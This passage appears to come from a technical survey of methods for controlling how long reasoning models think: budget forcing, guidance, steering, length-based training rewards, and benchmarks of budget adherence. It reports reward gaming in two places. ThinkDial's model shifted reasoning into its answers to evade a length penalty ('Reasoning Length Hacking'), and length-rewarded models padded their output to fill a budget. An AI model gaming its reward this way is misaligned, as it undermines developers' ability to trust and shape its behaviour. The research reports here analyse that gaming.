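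The baseline is also puzzling. The model scored 62.5 percent on MATH-500 without a cap, but *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.6 percent for the same model with full thinking and 74.8 percent with thinking skipped. Both groups used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token. A random sample of 200 problems has a standard error of only about 3.4 percentage points here, so sampling can't explain the gap. The groups may have extracted final answers from the outputs differently. Until someone explains the gap, a threshold of 95 percent of the lower baseline is hard to interpret.

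*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found a more gradual loss of correct answers. It first recorded complete reasoning, which averaged about 2,391 tokens per problem, then cut it short and prompted immediately for the answer. Over 90 percent of the originally correct answers stayed correct when the first three-quarters of the reasoning was kept, about 75 percent when half was kept, and nearly 50 percent when a quarter was kept. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary for many problems, but a quarter of it, roughly 600 tokens on average, was too little for more than half of the problems originally answered correctly.

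How much thinking is enough also depends on the task. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams whose members have different information and must take the right actions on a simulated bomb. With Qwen-3.8-Flash, teams succeeded in 20.4 percent of episodes without thinking, 30.6 percent with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7 percent with no cap. The cap nearly halved the success rate compared with uncapped thinking, though the same limit would be generous for grade-school arithmetic.

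### Whether prolonged thinking helps

The early gains in s1 encouraged the idea that making a model think longer could improve its answers. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested this on three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on R1's outputs. They suppressed the end marker and added "Wait" repeatedly, up to the models' limit of 32,000 tokens.

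Accuracy rose and then fell as Ghosal and colleagues added more "Wait"s. The smallest model scored 82.2 percent on GSM8K when it stopped naturally, after an average of 385 thinking tokens. It scored 87.3 percent when "Wait"s raised the average to 1,100 tokens, and 70.3 percent at 15,980 tokens. The general pattern was the same on MATH-500 and the AIME. These results are compatible with s1, where a few "Wait"s helped slightly and adding more brought no further gain, because Ghosal and colleagues prolonged the thinking much further.

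They propose that longer thinking spreads the model's answers over a wider range. In their simplified model, answers lie on a line and follow a normal distribution. The reward for an answer follows a bell curve that peaks at the best answer and has a variance of its own. If $d$ is the distance between the model's average answer and the best one, and $v$ is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

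$$R = \frac{e^{-d^2/2v}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

Suppose that the model's average answer is 2 units from the best one and the reward has a variance of 1. With an answer variance of 0.25, the expected reward is 0.072, because few answers land near the peak. It rises to 0.121 at a variance of 3, then falls to 0.074 at a variance of 24, because most answers land too far from the peak on either side. The average answer is the same in all three cases. If the average is already close to the peak, extra variance only lowers the reward.

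To test this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and calculated their entropy, a measure of how widely they vary. For the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. They conclude that the early gain in accuracy is largely an illusion caused by randomness.

The entropy results fit that explanation but don't establish it. Repetitive or confused reasoning could make answers both more varied and less accurate, without the variance causing the errors. The simplified model also gives partial credit for numerically close answers, which mathematical answers don't usually earn. And "illusion" is too strong a word for the early gain. Accuracy is the chance that a sampled answer is correct, so a rise from 82.2 to 87.3 percent helps the user even if it comes from wider sampling.

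They also made a comparison that is more useful in practice, dividing the same number of thinking tokens among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, enough for around 41 attempts of the smallest model's usual length, accuracy was 10.1 points higher than with one natural attempt. Using those tokens for a single prolonged attempt lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. Majority voting needs answers that software can match exactly, so it suits numbers better than essays.

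Ghosal and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested larger ones and found that forcing a 14-billion-parameter model to use its whole budget had little benefit, while doing the same with a 70-billion-parameter model sometimes lowered accuracy. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes a prolonged run in which a small model reached the correct answer well within its budget. A forced restart then led it to reopen parts of the problem it had already solved, and it ended with a wrong answer.

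*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trained a special token to replace "Wait". The learned token produced larger gains where "Wait" already improved accuracy, but no statistically significant gain where "Wait" didn't.

### Gentler ways to change the length

Budget forcing does nothing until the model reaches the limit, so it may cut off the model's thinking halfway through a calculation. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a processor that raises the probability of the end marker once the model has used about 95 percent of its budget, then forces the marker at the limit.

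Li and colleagues start much earlier. In their method, budget guidance, a small second model predicts how many thinking tokens would remain after each possible next token. The software then favours tokens that are likely to lead to an end within the budget. At position $t$, with a budget of $\bar{l}$ tokens, it calculates

$$p(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t}, L_t \le \bar{l}-t) \propto p(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t}) \cdot \Pr(L_t \le \bar{l}-t \mid X, Y_{<t}, Y_t)$$

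where $X$ is the question, $Y_{<t}$ the reasoning so far, $Y_t$ the next token and $L_t$ the remaining length. The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for a token. The second is the predicted chance of finishing in time after that token.

Suppose that only two words can start the next paragraph, "Wait" with a probability of 0.6 and "So" with a probability of 0.4. The predictor gives a 20 percent chance of finishing within the budget after "Wait" and a 70 percent chance after "So". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of finishing within the budget gives 0.12 and 0.28, which the software rescales to 0.3 and 0.7 so that they add up to 1. "So" is now the more likely word, but the model can still generate "Wait".

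The predictor takes the main model's internal state as input and outputs a probability distribution over the remaining length. Li and colleagues trained it on recorded mathematical reasoning and left the main model unchanged. Their software adjusts the probabilities only at the start of each paragraph, which added 0.6 percent to the total running time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

In principle, a researcher could get the same distribution by generating complete responses until one was short enough. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with s1-32B and needed an average of 655 attempts per response at their tightest limit. Budget guidance approximates that distribution in one attempt, to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

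Li and colleagues compared it with budget forcing at similar average lengths.

| Model and method | MATH-500 accuracy | Thinking tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, full thinking | 91.6% | 2,598 | 36.7% | 4,446 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, budget forcing | 86.0% | 1,547 | 16.7% | 2,015 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, budget guidance | 88.2% | 1,329 | 33.3% | 2,046 |
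| Qwen3-8B, full thinking | 96.2% | 4,613 | 73.3% | 13,660 |
| Qwen3-8B, budget forcing | 90.2% | 2,545 | 43.3% | 4,010 |
| Qwen3-8B, budget guidance | 93.0% | 2,062 | 50.0% | 3,981 |

Budget guidance gave higher accuracy than budget forcing in every comparison, so some of the harm from budget forcing comes from the abrupt stop. Thinking less still lowered accuracy under guidance. With Qwen3-8B on the AIME, guidance recovered only two of the nine problems that budget forcing lost.

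Lin, Fu and colleagues (*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, 2025) changed a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They had noticed that the shortest responses of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B tended to begin with words such as "To", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Starting the thinking with "To" made the model's responses 5.4 times shorter on average over four benchmarks, but the model kept only 60 percent of its accuracy.

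The opening word gave them a way to generate a short and a long response to the same mathematics problem. They ran the beginnings of both through the model, recorded the activations at the last token, and took the difference. From many such pairs, they extracted the main direction in which the short responses differed from the long ones. This direction is a vector, $v^l$, for each layer $l$. During generation, their software adds a multiple of it to the layer's activations, $h^l$, at every token:

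$$h^l \leftarrow h^l + \alpha \cdot v^l$$

A positive $\alpha$ produces brisker steps and shorter responses. A negative one produces more checking and backtracking.

At four positive strengths, accuracy was on average 8.2 to 11.4 percentage points higher than when the software stopped the model at a matching length and prompted for an answer. Negative strengths raised accuracy above the model's normal level by an average of 0.5 to 1.5 points. This gain was small, but the result was better than adding "Wait", which sometimes lowered accuracy. Lin and colleagues also varied the strength within a response based on estimated difficulty, which raised average accuracy by 1.3 percent and used 8.6 percent fewer tokens.

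Steering requires access to the model's activations, so customers who use a model through a company's servers can't apply it themselves. It also doesn't let developers request a number of tokens directly. The same $\alpha$ changes the length by different amounts in different models. A developer who wanted 1,000 thinking tokens would have to find a suitable $\alpha$ by trial and error, then add a hard cap for the responses that still ran over.

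## Experiments that train models to a requested length

Stating a budget in the prompt is the simplest way to control length, but models usually don't keep to it unless they have been trained to. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the 2024 AIME problems with budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. They told it to finish within 100 tokens of the budget and to take the budget "very seriously". R1 used about 8,000 tokens at every setting. Doubling the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 lengthened its responses by about 20 percent, and raising it to 32,000 added only another 5 percent. Accuracy did not correlate with the budget, and two other wordings of the prompt produced the same pattern. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that stating a token budget in the prompt did not reliably limit reasoning about programs.

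This is unsurprising because R1's training rewarded correctness and format, with no penalty for ignoring a budget. Marjanović and colleagues therefore tried adding length to the reward.

### Why one length reward worked and another failed

They ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model than R1, with an arithmetic puzzle called CountDown. The model receives a few numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a target of 15, for example, it could answer (4 × 3) + 5 − 2. Each prompt stated a budget, and the reward was

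$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{length}}$$

They tried two versions of the last term. With a budget of $L$ tokens and a response of $n$ tokens, MaxLength equals 1 if $n < L$, and MaxDiff equals 1 if $|n - L| < 100$. Both are 0 otherwise.

MaxLength produced very short responses. A 50-token response earns the full length reward whether the budget is 300, 1,000 or 5,000, so the model can earn the reward on every problem while ignoring the budget. Under MaxDiff, a budget of 300 requires between 201 and 399 tokens and a budget of 1,000 requires between 901 and 1,099, so the model has to vary its length with the budget to earn the reward consistently. MaxDiff was the only version that led to consistent adherence.

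A 100-token window is easy to miss early in training. If every attempt at a problem misses it, they all get the same length reward, so the reward doesn't push the model toward any particular length. Marjanović and colleagues started with a window of 600 tokens and narrowed it to 100 over the first 1,000 steps, so that the model could learn the puzzle first. They trained this version for 1,300 steps and the others for 900, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, although more steps would hardly have made the MaxLength model write longer responses.

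The MaxDiff model was also the only one whose accuracy rose when the prompt asked for more thinking, but it was still less accurate than a model trained without a length reward.

### L1: exact targets and maximum lengths

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used a reward that changes gradually with length instead of switching between 0 and 1. They call their method Length Controlled Policy Optimization. In the instruction added to each training problem, "Think for N tokens", N is a random number from 100 to 4,000. An attempt with $n$ tokens and a target of $N$ scores

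$$r_{\text{exact}} = C - \alpha\,|N-n|$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. The length $n$ covers the whole response, so a model gains nothing by moving its reasoning from the thinking region into the answer.

For users who only want an upper limit, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second model with the reward

$$r_{\text{max}} = C \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(N-n)+\delta,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

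where $\delta$ is 0.5 and "clip" replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. They give a value of $\alpha$ only for the exact reward. If it is the same here, a correct answer of 1,400 tokens with a target of 1,000 scores 1 − 0.0003 × 400 = 0.88 under the exact reward and 0.5 − 0.0003 × 400 = 0.38 under the maximum-length reward. Other responses to the same request would score as follows.

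| Response, with a target of 1,000 tokens | Exact reward | Maximum-length reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 1,400 tokens | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 1,400 tokens | −0.12 | 0.00 |

Under the exact reward, the correct 1,400-token answer scores higher than the correct 400-token one because it is closer to the target. Under the maximum-length reward, the 400-token answer scores higher. Correctness matters more than length in both. With the exact reward, a correct answer can miss the target by 3,333 tokens before it scores no better than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. With the maximum-length reward, a correct answer keeps some reward until it is about 1,667 tokens over. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty over a sharp cutoff because the model learns from differences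 in reward between attempts.

The researchers started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Training with the exact reward for 700 steps produced L1-Exact. Training that model for another 120 steps with the maximum-length reward produced L1-Max. To save computation, they limited responses during training to about 4,000 tokens, although the original model's training had allowed 24,000.

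### How closely L1 matched its targets

Aggarwal and Welleck tested target lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, L1-Exact's mean error was about 3 percent, or about 30 tokens on a request for 1,000. R1, asked in words for the same length, used about eight times as many tokens as requested. A number in the prompt can therefore control response length, provided the model has learned to follow it.

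Individual responses missed the target length by more than the 3 percent suggests. The mean error compares the average length with the target, so responses of 700 and 1,300 tokens would give an error of zero for a target of 1,000. The root-mean-square error, in which misses in opposite directions don't cancel, was 18 percent. Training for another 500 steps reduced it to 10 percent but slightly lowered accuracy at the longer targets.

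The skill transferred only partly to other subjects. The mean error was 21 percent on general reasoning questions from graduate-level science and law school admission tests, and 41 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The larger errors on MMLU came mainly at high budgets, where Aggarwal and Welleck think long reasoning is mostly unnecessary. The extra 500 training steps, again on mathematics, roughly halved the mean error on the reasoning questions and reduced it to 24 percent on MMLU.

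The L1 paper compares its model with budget forcing by applying the s1 method to the original DeepScaleR model. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing's, and more than double it. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of baseline, because DeepScaleR had learned to reason at lengths far above 1,000 tokens and budget forcing cut it off early. But a user who needs a short answer from DeepScaleR also has to choose between cutting it off and training it to a requested length, and training gave the better result.

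Length control lowered accuracy on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, the original model scored 27.3 percent, and a version retrained with the 4,000-token limit but no length reward scored 25.4 percent. L1-Exact scored 22.5 percent and L1-Max 21.5 percent. The shorter limit therefore accounts for about two points of the loss, and learning to follow a length accounts for roughly another three or four. These differences are imprecise because the exam has only 30 problems. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Exact was about one point below the retrained version, and L1-Max matched it.

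### What fills the extra tokens

The exact reward strongly encourages padding. If the target is 3,600 tokens and the model solves the problem in 500, it scores 0.07 if it stops there and 1 if it continues to 3,600, whatever the other 3,100 tokens contain. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that L1-Exact may use more tokens than simple problems need. L1-Max often outperformed it with as few as half the tokens, so many of L1-Exact's tokens contributed little.

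A response from the CountDown experiment looks like padding too. The model had a budget of about 300 tokens to make 18 from 73, 91 and 36. It found (36 + 73) − 91, then worked through the same sum three more times, with statements in between that it had stayed within the budget. Marjanović and colleagues present this as evidence that the model had become more aware of its token use. The repetition suggests that it had also learned to use up its budget.

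Some of the extra text in L1's longer responses was useful, however. In one problem about complex numbers, L1-Exact had to add 104,976 and 186,624. With a target of 512 tokens, it gave the sum as 391,600, which led to a wrong final answer. With 3,600 tokens, it gave the correct sum, 291,600, checked the square root and answered correctly. Aggarwal and Welleck also counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning. Relative to length, terms for checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. Checking can catch a mistake or merely repeat a correct step, so a word count can't show how much of it was useful. The rise in accuracy with length is better evidence that some of the checking helped.

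L1-Max has the opposite incentive. With $\alpha$ at 0.0003, a correct answer to a 3,600-token request earns the full reward only if it is at most 1,933 tokens long. Training therefore encouraged the model to use half the budget, so doing that isn't evidence that it misread the request. The model could also stop before checking its work properly, since a risky short answer may earn more reward on average than a careful long one.

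### Training that only makes responses shorter

Many length rewards leave the user's request out altogether. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used one to train its model Kimi k1.5. He, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkDial*, who adapted it for their own system, score attempt $i$ by comparing its length with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}$$

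A correct attempt receives $\lambda_i$ on top of its reward for correctness. A wrong attempt receives $\lambda_i$ only if $\lambda_i$ is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. If the attempts at a problem range from 800 to 2,000 tokens, a correct one gains 0.5 at 800 tokens, nothing at 1,400 and loses 0.5 at 2,000. If every attempt later becomes half as long, the scores stay the same, because they depend only on how the attempts' lengths compare within the group, so the pressure to shorten continues. The formula takes no number from the user.

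ThinkPrune instead shortens reasoning by progressively lowering the token limit during reinforcement learning, according to *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026). *LACONIC* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to keep its average length near a fixed budget, with a separate version for each of four budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The averages stayed close to their budgets, but a user would have to load a different version to change from 1,500 tokens to 1,000.

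*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) trains a model without a length penalty by having it solve several problems within one shared token budget, for example three problems in 5,120 tokens. Long reasoning on the first problem can leave too few tokens for the third, which then gets no reward. The model learned to write shorter solutions, and they stayed short when it later received one problem at a time.

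None of these methods lets the user adjust the length. *CtrlCoT* (2026) trains one model that accepts a requested length and one that doesn't, both by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. The first model's examples pair each problem with solutions of several lengths, and each prompt requests roughly the number of tokens in its solution. The second model learns from short correct solutions with no number attached, so it writes briefly by default.

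### Separate budgets for thinking and answering

In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) combined training with budget forcing, which stops the thinking when its budget runs out. They reserved a separate budget for the answer.

They also cut off the model's thinking during training. Each attempt had up to 1,000 tokens for thinking and 1,000 for the answer, so the model practised answering from unfinished reasoning. The reward depended only on task performance, not length. The mathematics model, E1-Math-1.5B, started from the same DeepScaleR model as L1 and needed only 200 training steps.

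Xu and colleagues then combined the two models, using one to write the thinking and the other to write the answer. This table gives the accuracy of these combinations on the 2024 AIME, with answers limited to 1,000 tokens.

| Thinking by | Answer by | 500 thinking tokens | 1,000 thinking tokens | 3,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | 2.1% | 4.8% | 20.0% |
| E1 | DeepScaleR | 3.5% | 7.9% | 24.0% |
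| DeepScaleR | E1 | 10.8% | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| E1 | E1 | 13.5% | 17.5% | 27.9% |

Most of the improvement at tight budgets came from the answers. E1 had become better at finishing from incomplete thinking, which may also explain why training at one budget helped at others. But a 1,000-token answer leaves room to keep working on the problem, especially after only 500 tokens of thinking. Xu and colleagues report that E1's answers on the AIME grew slightly longer as its thinking budget shrank. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reasoning that E1 did in its answer, after the marker that closes the thinking section.

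Without a cap, E1 scored 35.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.0 percent for DeepScaleR, 27.1 percent for L1-Max and 24.2 percent for L1-Exact. It used 32 percent fewer tokens than DeepScaleR. A second round of training with 3,000 thinking tokens slightly lowered its accuracy under caps.

The method also worked on a larger programming model. DeepCoder, with 14 billion parameters, scored below 10 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, when its budget was under 4,000 tokens. After training, it scored 37.3 percent with 1,000 thinking tokens and 47.0 percent with 4,000. With no cap, training raised its score from 58.1 to 58.4 percent and reduced its average token use from 17,815 to 11,145.

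E1 never receives its budget in the prompt. Software enforces the limit, and training reduces the harm from cutting the model off. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can follow a requested length, though that may not matter to a developer with a firm limit.

### Reminders of how much budget remains

A model that sees its budget only at the start has to estimate how much it has used. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had software insert eight special tokens during generation, spaced an eighth of the budget apart, to signal how much remains. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, one appears every 125 tokens. Anthropic's task budgets use a similar idea, with a running countdown.

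Wen and colleagues first used 41,000 worked solutions to teach models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters what the reminders mean. They set each solution's budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50 tokens, so a solution of 1,412 tokens had a budget of 1,450. They left this small gap so that the models would learn to stop when they had finished rather than fill the remaining space.

Reinforcement learning followed. Out of a total reward of 1, correctness earned 0.7, format 0.15 and length up to 0.15. The length part was proportional to

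$$\max\left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{B-n}{B}\right)^2,\;0\right)$$

where $B$ is the budget, and $\gamma$ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for responses over it. An overshoot of 10 percent therefore costs as much as an undershoot of 40 percent. The running example's 1,400 tokens, 40 percent over, would earn no length reward at all, but a correct answer in the right format would still score 0.85.

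Training began with budgets of 6,000 tokens, lowered them in stages to 2,000, and ended with a mixture of all budgets. Wen and colleagues measured how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished within its budget on MATH-500 without being stopped.

| Budget | Within budget, after the first stage | Within budget, after all stages | Accuracy, after the first stage | Accuracy, after all stages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
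| 2,000 | 47.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 67.8% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 76.2% | 95.0% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 97.2% | 84.6% | 87.4% |

Adherence to the requested length improved greatly, while accuracy hardly changed. At 2,000 tokens, the model still overran on a fifth of the problems. In those cases, the software cut off its reasoning and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer.

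A model can score well on this measure by stopping far too early, so Wen and colleagues also checked how much of the budget the successful responses used. ThinkPrune often left much of the budget unused, while BudgetThinker used more of it. Over MATH-500 and the AMC, another American mathematics competition, BudgetThinker was on average 4.2 percent more accurate than the original models and 5.7 percent more accurate than ThinkPrune. On the harder AIME, the three were about equal. At 10,000 tokens, BudgetThinker scored 28.90 percent and the original model 28.88 percent.

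The reminders contributed to the result. Eight reminders spaced in proportion to the budget gave higher accuracy than none, and did better than one every 50 or 250 tokens. L1 shows that a model can learn to match a length fairly well without reminders, but the two methods are hard to compare directly because Aggarwal and Welleck measured distance from a target, while Wen and colleagues counted responses that stayed under a limit.

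### Trained low, medium and high modes

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to follow named levels such as "low" and "high", like those in commercial products, instead of numbers. The model has more than 20 times as many parameters as L1. The low-mode prompt includes a warning that every second of thinking is expensive, and the high-mode prompt includes a statement that time is unlimited.

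To teach the model what the modes mean, He and colleagues used complete reasoning for high mode and cut it to half its length for medium and a quarter for low. They added a sentence to end the thinking, generated a new answer, and kept the example only if the answer was correct and the text coherent. The high-mode examples could still contain poor reasoning. In one, the model reasons about a geometry problem for more than 20,000 tokens, derives a wrong length, then settles on the correct answer, 6, because it has spent so long on the problem.

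They then used reinforcement learning in high mode alone. In the next stage of training, the Kimi-style length reward had full weight in low mode, half weight in medium mode and no weight in high mode. The same shortening reward can thus make length adjustable if its strength depends on the prompt.

He and colleagues say the model met their targets of using half the tokens in medium mode with less than 10 percent loss of performance, and a quarter in low mode with less than 15 percent loss. Their combined scores cast doubt on this claim for low mode on hard problems. Each score averages the share of accuracy kept and the share of tokens saved, relative to a version trained for accuracy alone. A model that just reached the low-mode targets, keeping 85 percent of the accuracy and saving 75 percent of the tokens, would score 80. In low mode, the model scored 99.3 on easy GSM8K problems but 63.4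 on the 2024 AIME and 57.1 on the 2025 exam. Unless the targets used a different baseline, low mode missed at least one target on each exam. Medium mode scored 68.3 on the 2024 exam and 70.2 on the 2025 exam, close to its target score of 70.

High mode's accuracy rose slightly, but only with the initial examples. Without them, the length rewards for low and medium also lowered high mode's accuracy, to about 85 percent of the baseline accuracy on both exams. Evidently, when a model is trained on several lengths at once, training for one length can affect how it behaves at another.

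The training also taught the model to move its reasoning into the answer, which He and colleagues call "Reasoning Length Hacking". Thinking tokens fell as intended, but answers grew so much that the total rose. The length reward counted the whole response, so it didn't reward this shift. He and colleagues trace the problem to their low-mode examples, where the shortened thinking had often continued in the answer.

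The reward increased by 0.5 if the answer contained no words such as "Wait", "Actually" or "Alternatively", and decreased by 0.5 if it contained any. Total length then fell along with thinking length. A keyword test can't detect reasoning that avoids those words, but the drop in total length shows that the model didn't simply write the same amount in different words.

ThinkDial's curves of accuracy against thinking tokens resemble those of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and o3-mini. The resemblance doesn't show how OpenAI trained its models, since different methods can produce similar curves. L1, E1, BudgetThinker and ThinkDial were trained mainly on mathematics or programming problems that software can grade. Their results make it plausible that much larger models could learn to follow a budget, but they don't show how well models would follow one in open-ended writing or in agent work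 that depends on what tools return.

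## Measurements of whether models keep to their budgets

L1 kept its average length close to the requested number because its training penalised every token of difference. Researchers have to test whether a model without that training keeps to a budget. They request a budget, count the thinking tokens the model generates, and calculate the adherence error, which is the generated count minus the request, divided by the request (+0.4 in the running example). Using half the requested tokens gives −0.5, and using double the request gives +1. The error can't go below −1, which means the model generated no thinking tokens, but it has no upper limit. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so it helps to know what share of responses went over the budget.

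A model can fail to follow a budget in three ways. It can overshoot a tight budget, so the user pays more and waits longer than planned. It can leave much of a generous budget unused, which is a failure only if the user meant the budget as a target rather than a limit. It can also meet the budget even though the request has not changed its reasoning. For example, a model that always uses about 500 tokens on one kind of problem will have almost no error when the budget is 500. A model can also reach a target by padding, as the CountDown model did. To detect either case, researchers have to vary the budget and check what changes in the reasoning.

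### Qwen3 with a budget in the prompt

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured adherence error in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The prompt asked each model to keep its thinking under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens when solving grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and no software enforced the limit. Verma ran the test with five random seeds and averaged the results.

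| Tokens requested | Tokens used, 8B | Error, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Tokens used, 30B | Error, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 433 | +0.69 | 92.0% | 397 | +0.55 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | +0.30 | 90.0% | 479 | −0.06 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | −0.28 | 89.3% | 565 | −0.45 | 96.7% |

With a budget of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used an average of 177 tokens more than the limit, a relative difference of 0.69 (177 / 256), and it exceeded the limit on 82.5 percent of the problems. With a budget of 1,024, it used an average of 735 tokens, 289 fewer than the limit, for a relative difference of −0.28. The prompt set an upper limit, so this average meets the user's request, but it doesn't show that the model still exceeded the limit on 15.7 percent of the problems.

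According to Verma, the model tends toward a natural length for each problem. It works through the steps, checks them and stops, largely regardless of the budget in the prompt. It would therefore exceed budgets below that length and leave tokens unused when the budget is above it. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly on the AIME, where it used about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget.

The explanation is incomplete, because the Qwen3 models did respond, though weakly, to the requested reasoning length. When it quadrupled, Qwen3-8B used 70 percent more tokens and Qwen3-30B-A3B used 42 percent more. Verma's claim that requesting more reasoning "changed neither the reasoning length nor the answer" is therefore too strong about the length.

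The small error of −0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B is probably a coincidence rather than evidence that the model followed its budget. Its average length ranged only from 397 to 565 tokens across all three budgets, and the 512-token budget happened to fall inside that range.

Accuracy stayed roughly flat, and Verma attributes the small differences to random variation between seeds. The flat accuracy means little because GSM8K is too easy. Qwen3-8B scored 93.2 percent on it in another of the book's experiments, apparently with thinking off, so extra thinking could barely raise accuracy. The model also kept thinking past 256 tokens, so the result doesn't show that 256 thinking tokens are enough. When Verma set a hard cap of 256 tokens on the whole response, with thinking on, the thinking used all of them and accuracy was 8.4 percent.

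Harder problems would be a better test because models naturally reason longer on them. The same requested lengths would then be tighter limits, and a model that obeyed them might lose accuracy. For users who need a firm limit, Verma recommends a token cap or a forced end to the thinking.

### Thinking tokens at each effort level

Adherence error doesn't apply to named levels, but researchers can still check whether a higher level produces more thinking. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, made this check on ten commercial models. The table gives the average thinking tokens per call for seven of them.

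| Model | Low | Medium | High | Calls without thinking, at high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 236 | 449 | 446 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 126 | 178 | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 18 | 47 | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 114 | 250 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 58 | 94 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 54 | 140 | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 57 | 143 | 0.1% |

Models used more thinking tokens at each higher effort level, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash used about the same number at medium and high. The increase from low to high ranged from 1.9 times for Gemini to 9.1 times for Claude Opus 5. Token use at different effort levels overlaps heavily between models. Gemini at low effort used more thinking tokens per call than Claude Opus 4.8 at high, and five times as many as Claude Opus 5 at high.

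According to Anthropic's guide, Claude "almost always thinks" at high effort, but the last column shows that Claude Opus 5 skipped thinking in about three-quarters of its calls at that level. The guide's description is therefore wrong for individual calls. It may be meant to cover a user's whole request, for which an agent can make a dozen calls, many of them probably routine.

The effort level mostly changed how often Claude Opus 5 thought. It thought in 4.7 percent of calls at low effort and 23.7 percent at high effort, about five times as often. Recalculating the averages for only those calls gives about 109 tokens at low effort and 196 at high effort, less than twice as many.

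The same model's token counts were quite different in *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which tests agents on 180 spatial tasks. Claude Opus 5 generated an average of 73,200 output tokens per task at low effort, 144,800 at high and 249,900 at max. Output therefore doubled from low to high, while thinking tokens per task in *CLASHarness* rose twelvefold, from 45 to 553. Part of the difference is that output tokens include visible text and tool calls, which could mask a larger rise in thinking. Even so, the model produced over a hundred times as many tokens at low effort in *Mine Odyssey* as at high effort in *CLASHarness*, so the task affects the count far more than the setting does.

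The steps between effort levels can be very uneven. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested agents on 66 scientific tasks and found that moving Claude Opus up one level, from high to xhigh, raised its median output about ninefold, from 5,100 tokens to 47,000. Maximum amounts also differ between companies. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of words such as "here" and "this", no model's average thinking fell as its effort level rose. Claude Opus 4.6 used 1,076 tokens per trial at max effort, compared with 7,611 for GPT-5.2 at xhigh.

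Some models have two adjacent effort levels that are the same setting. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis agents, reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high. Any difference in token counts between medium and high on Kimi K3 would therefore be noise.

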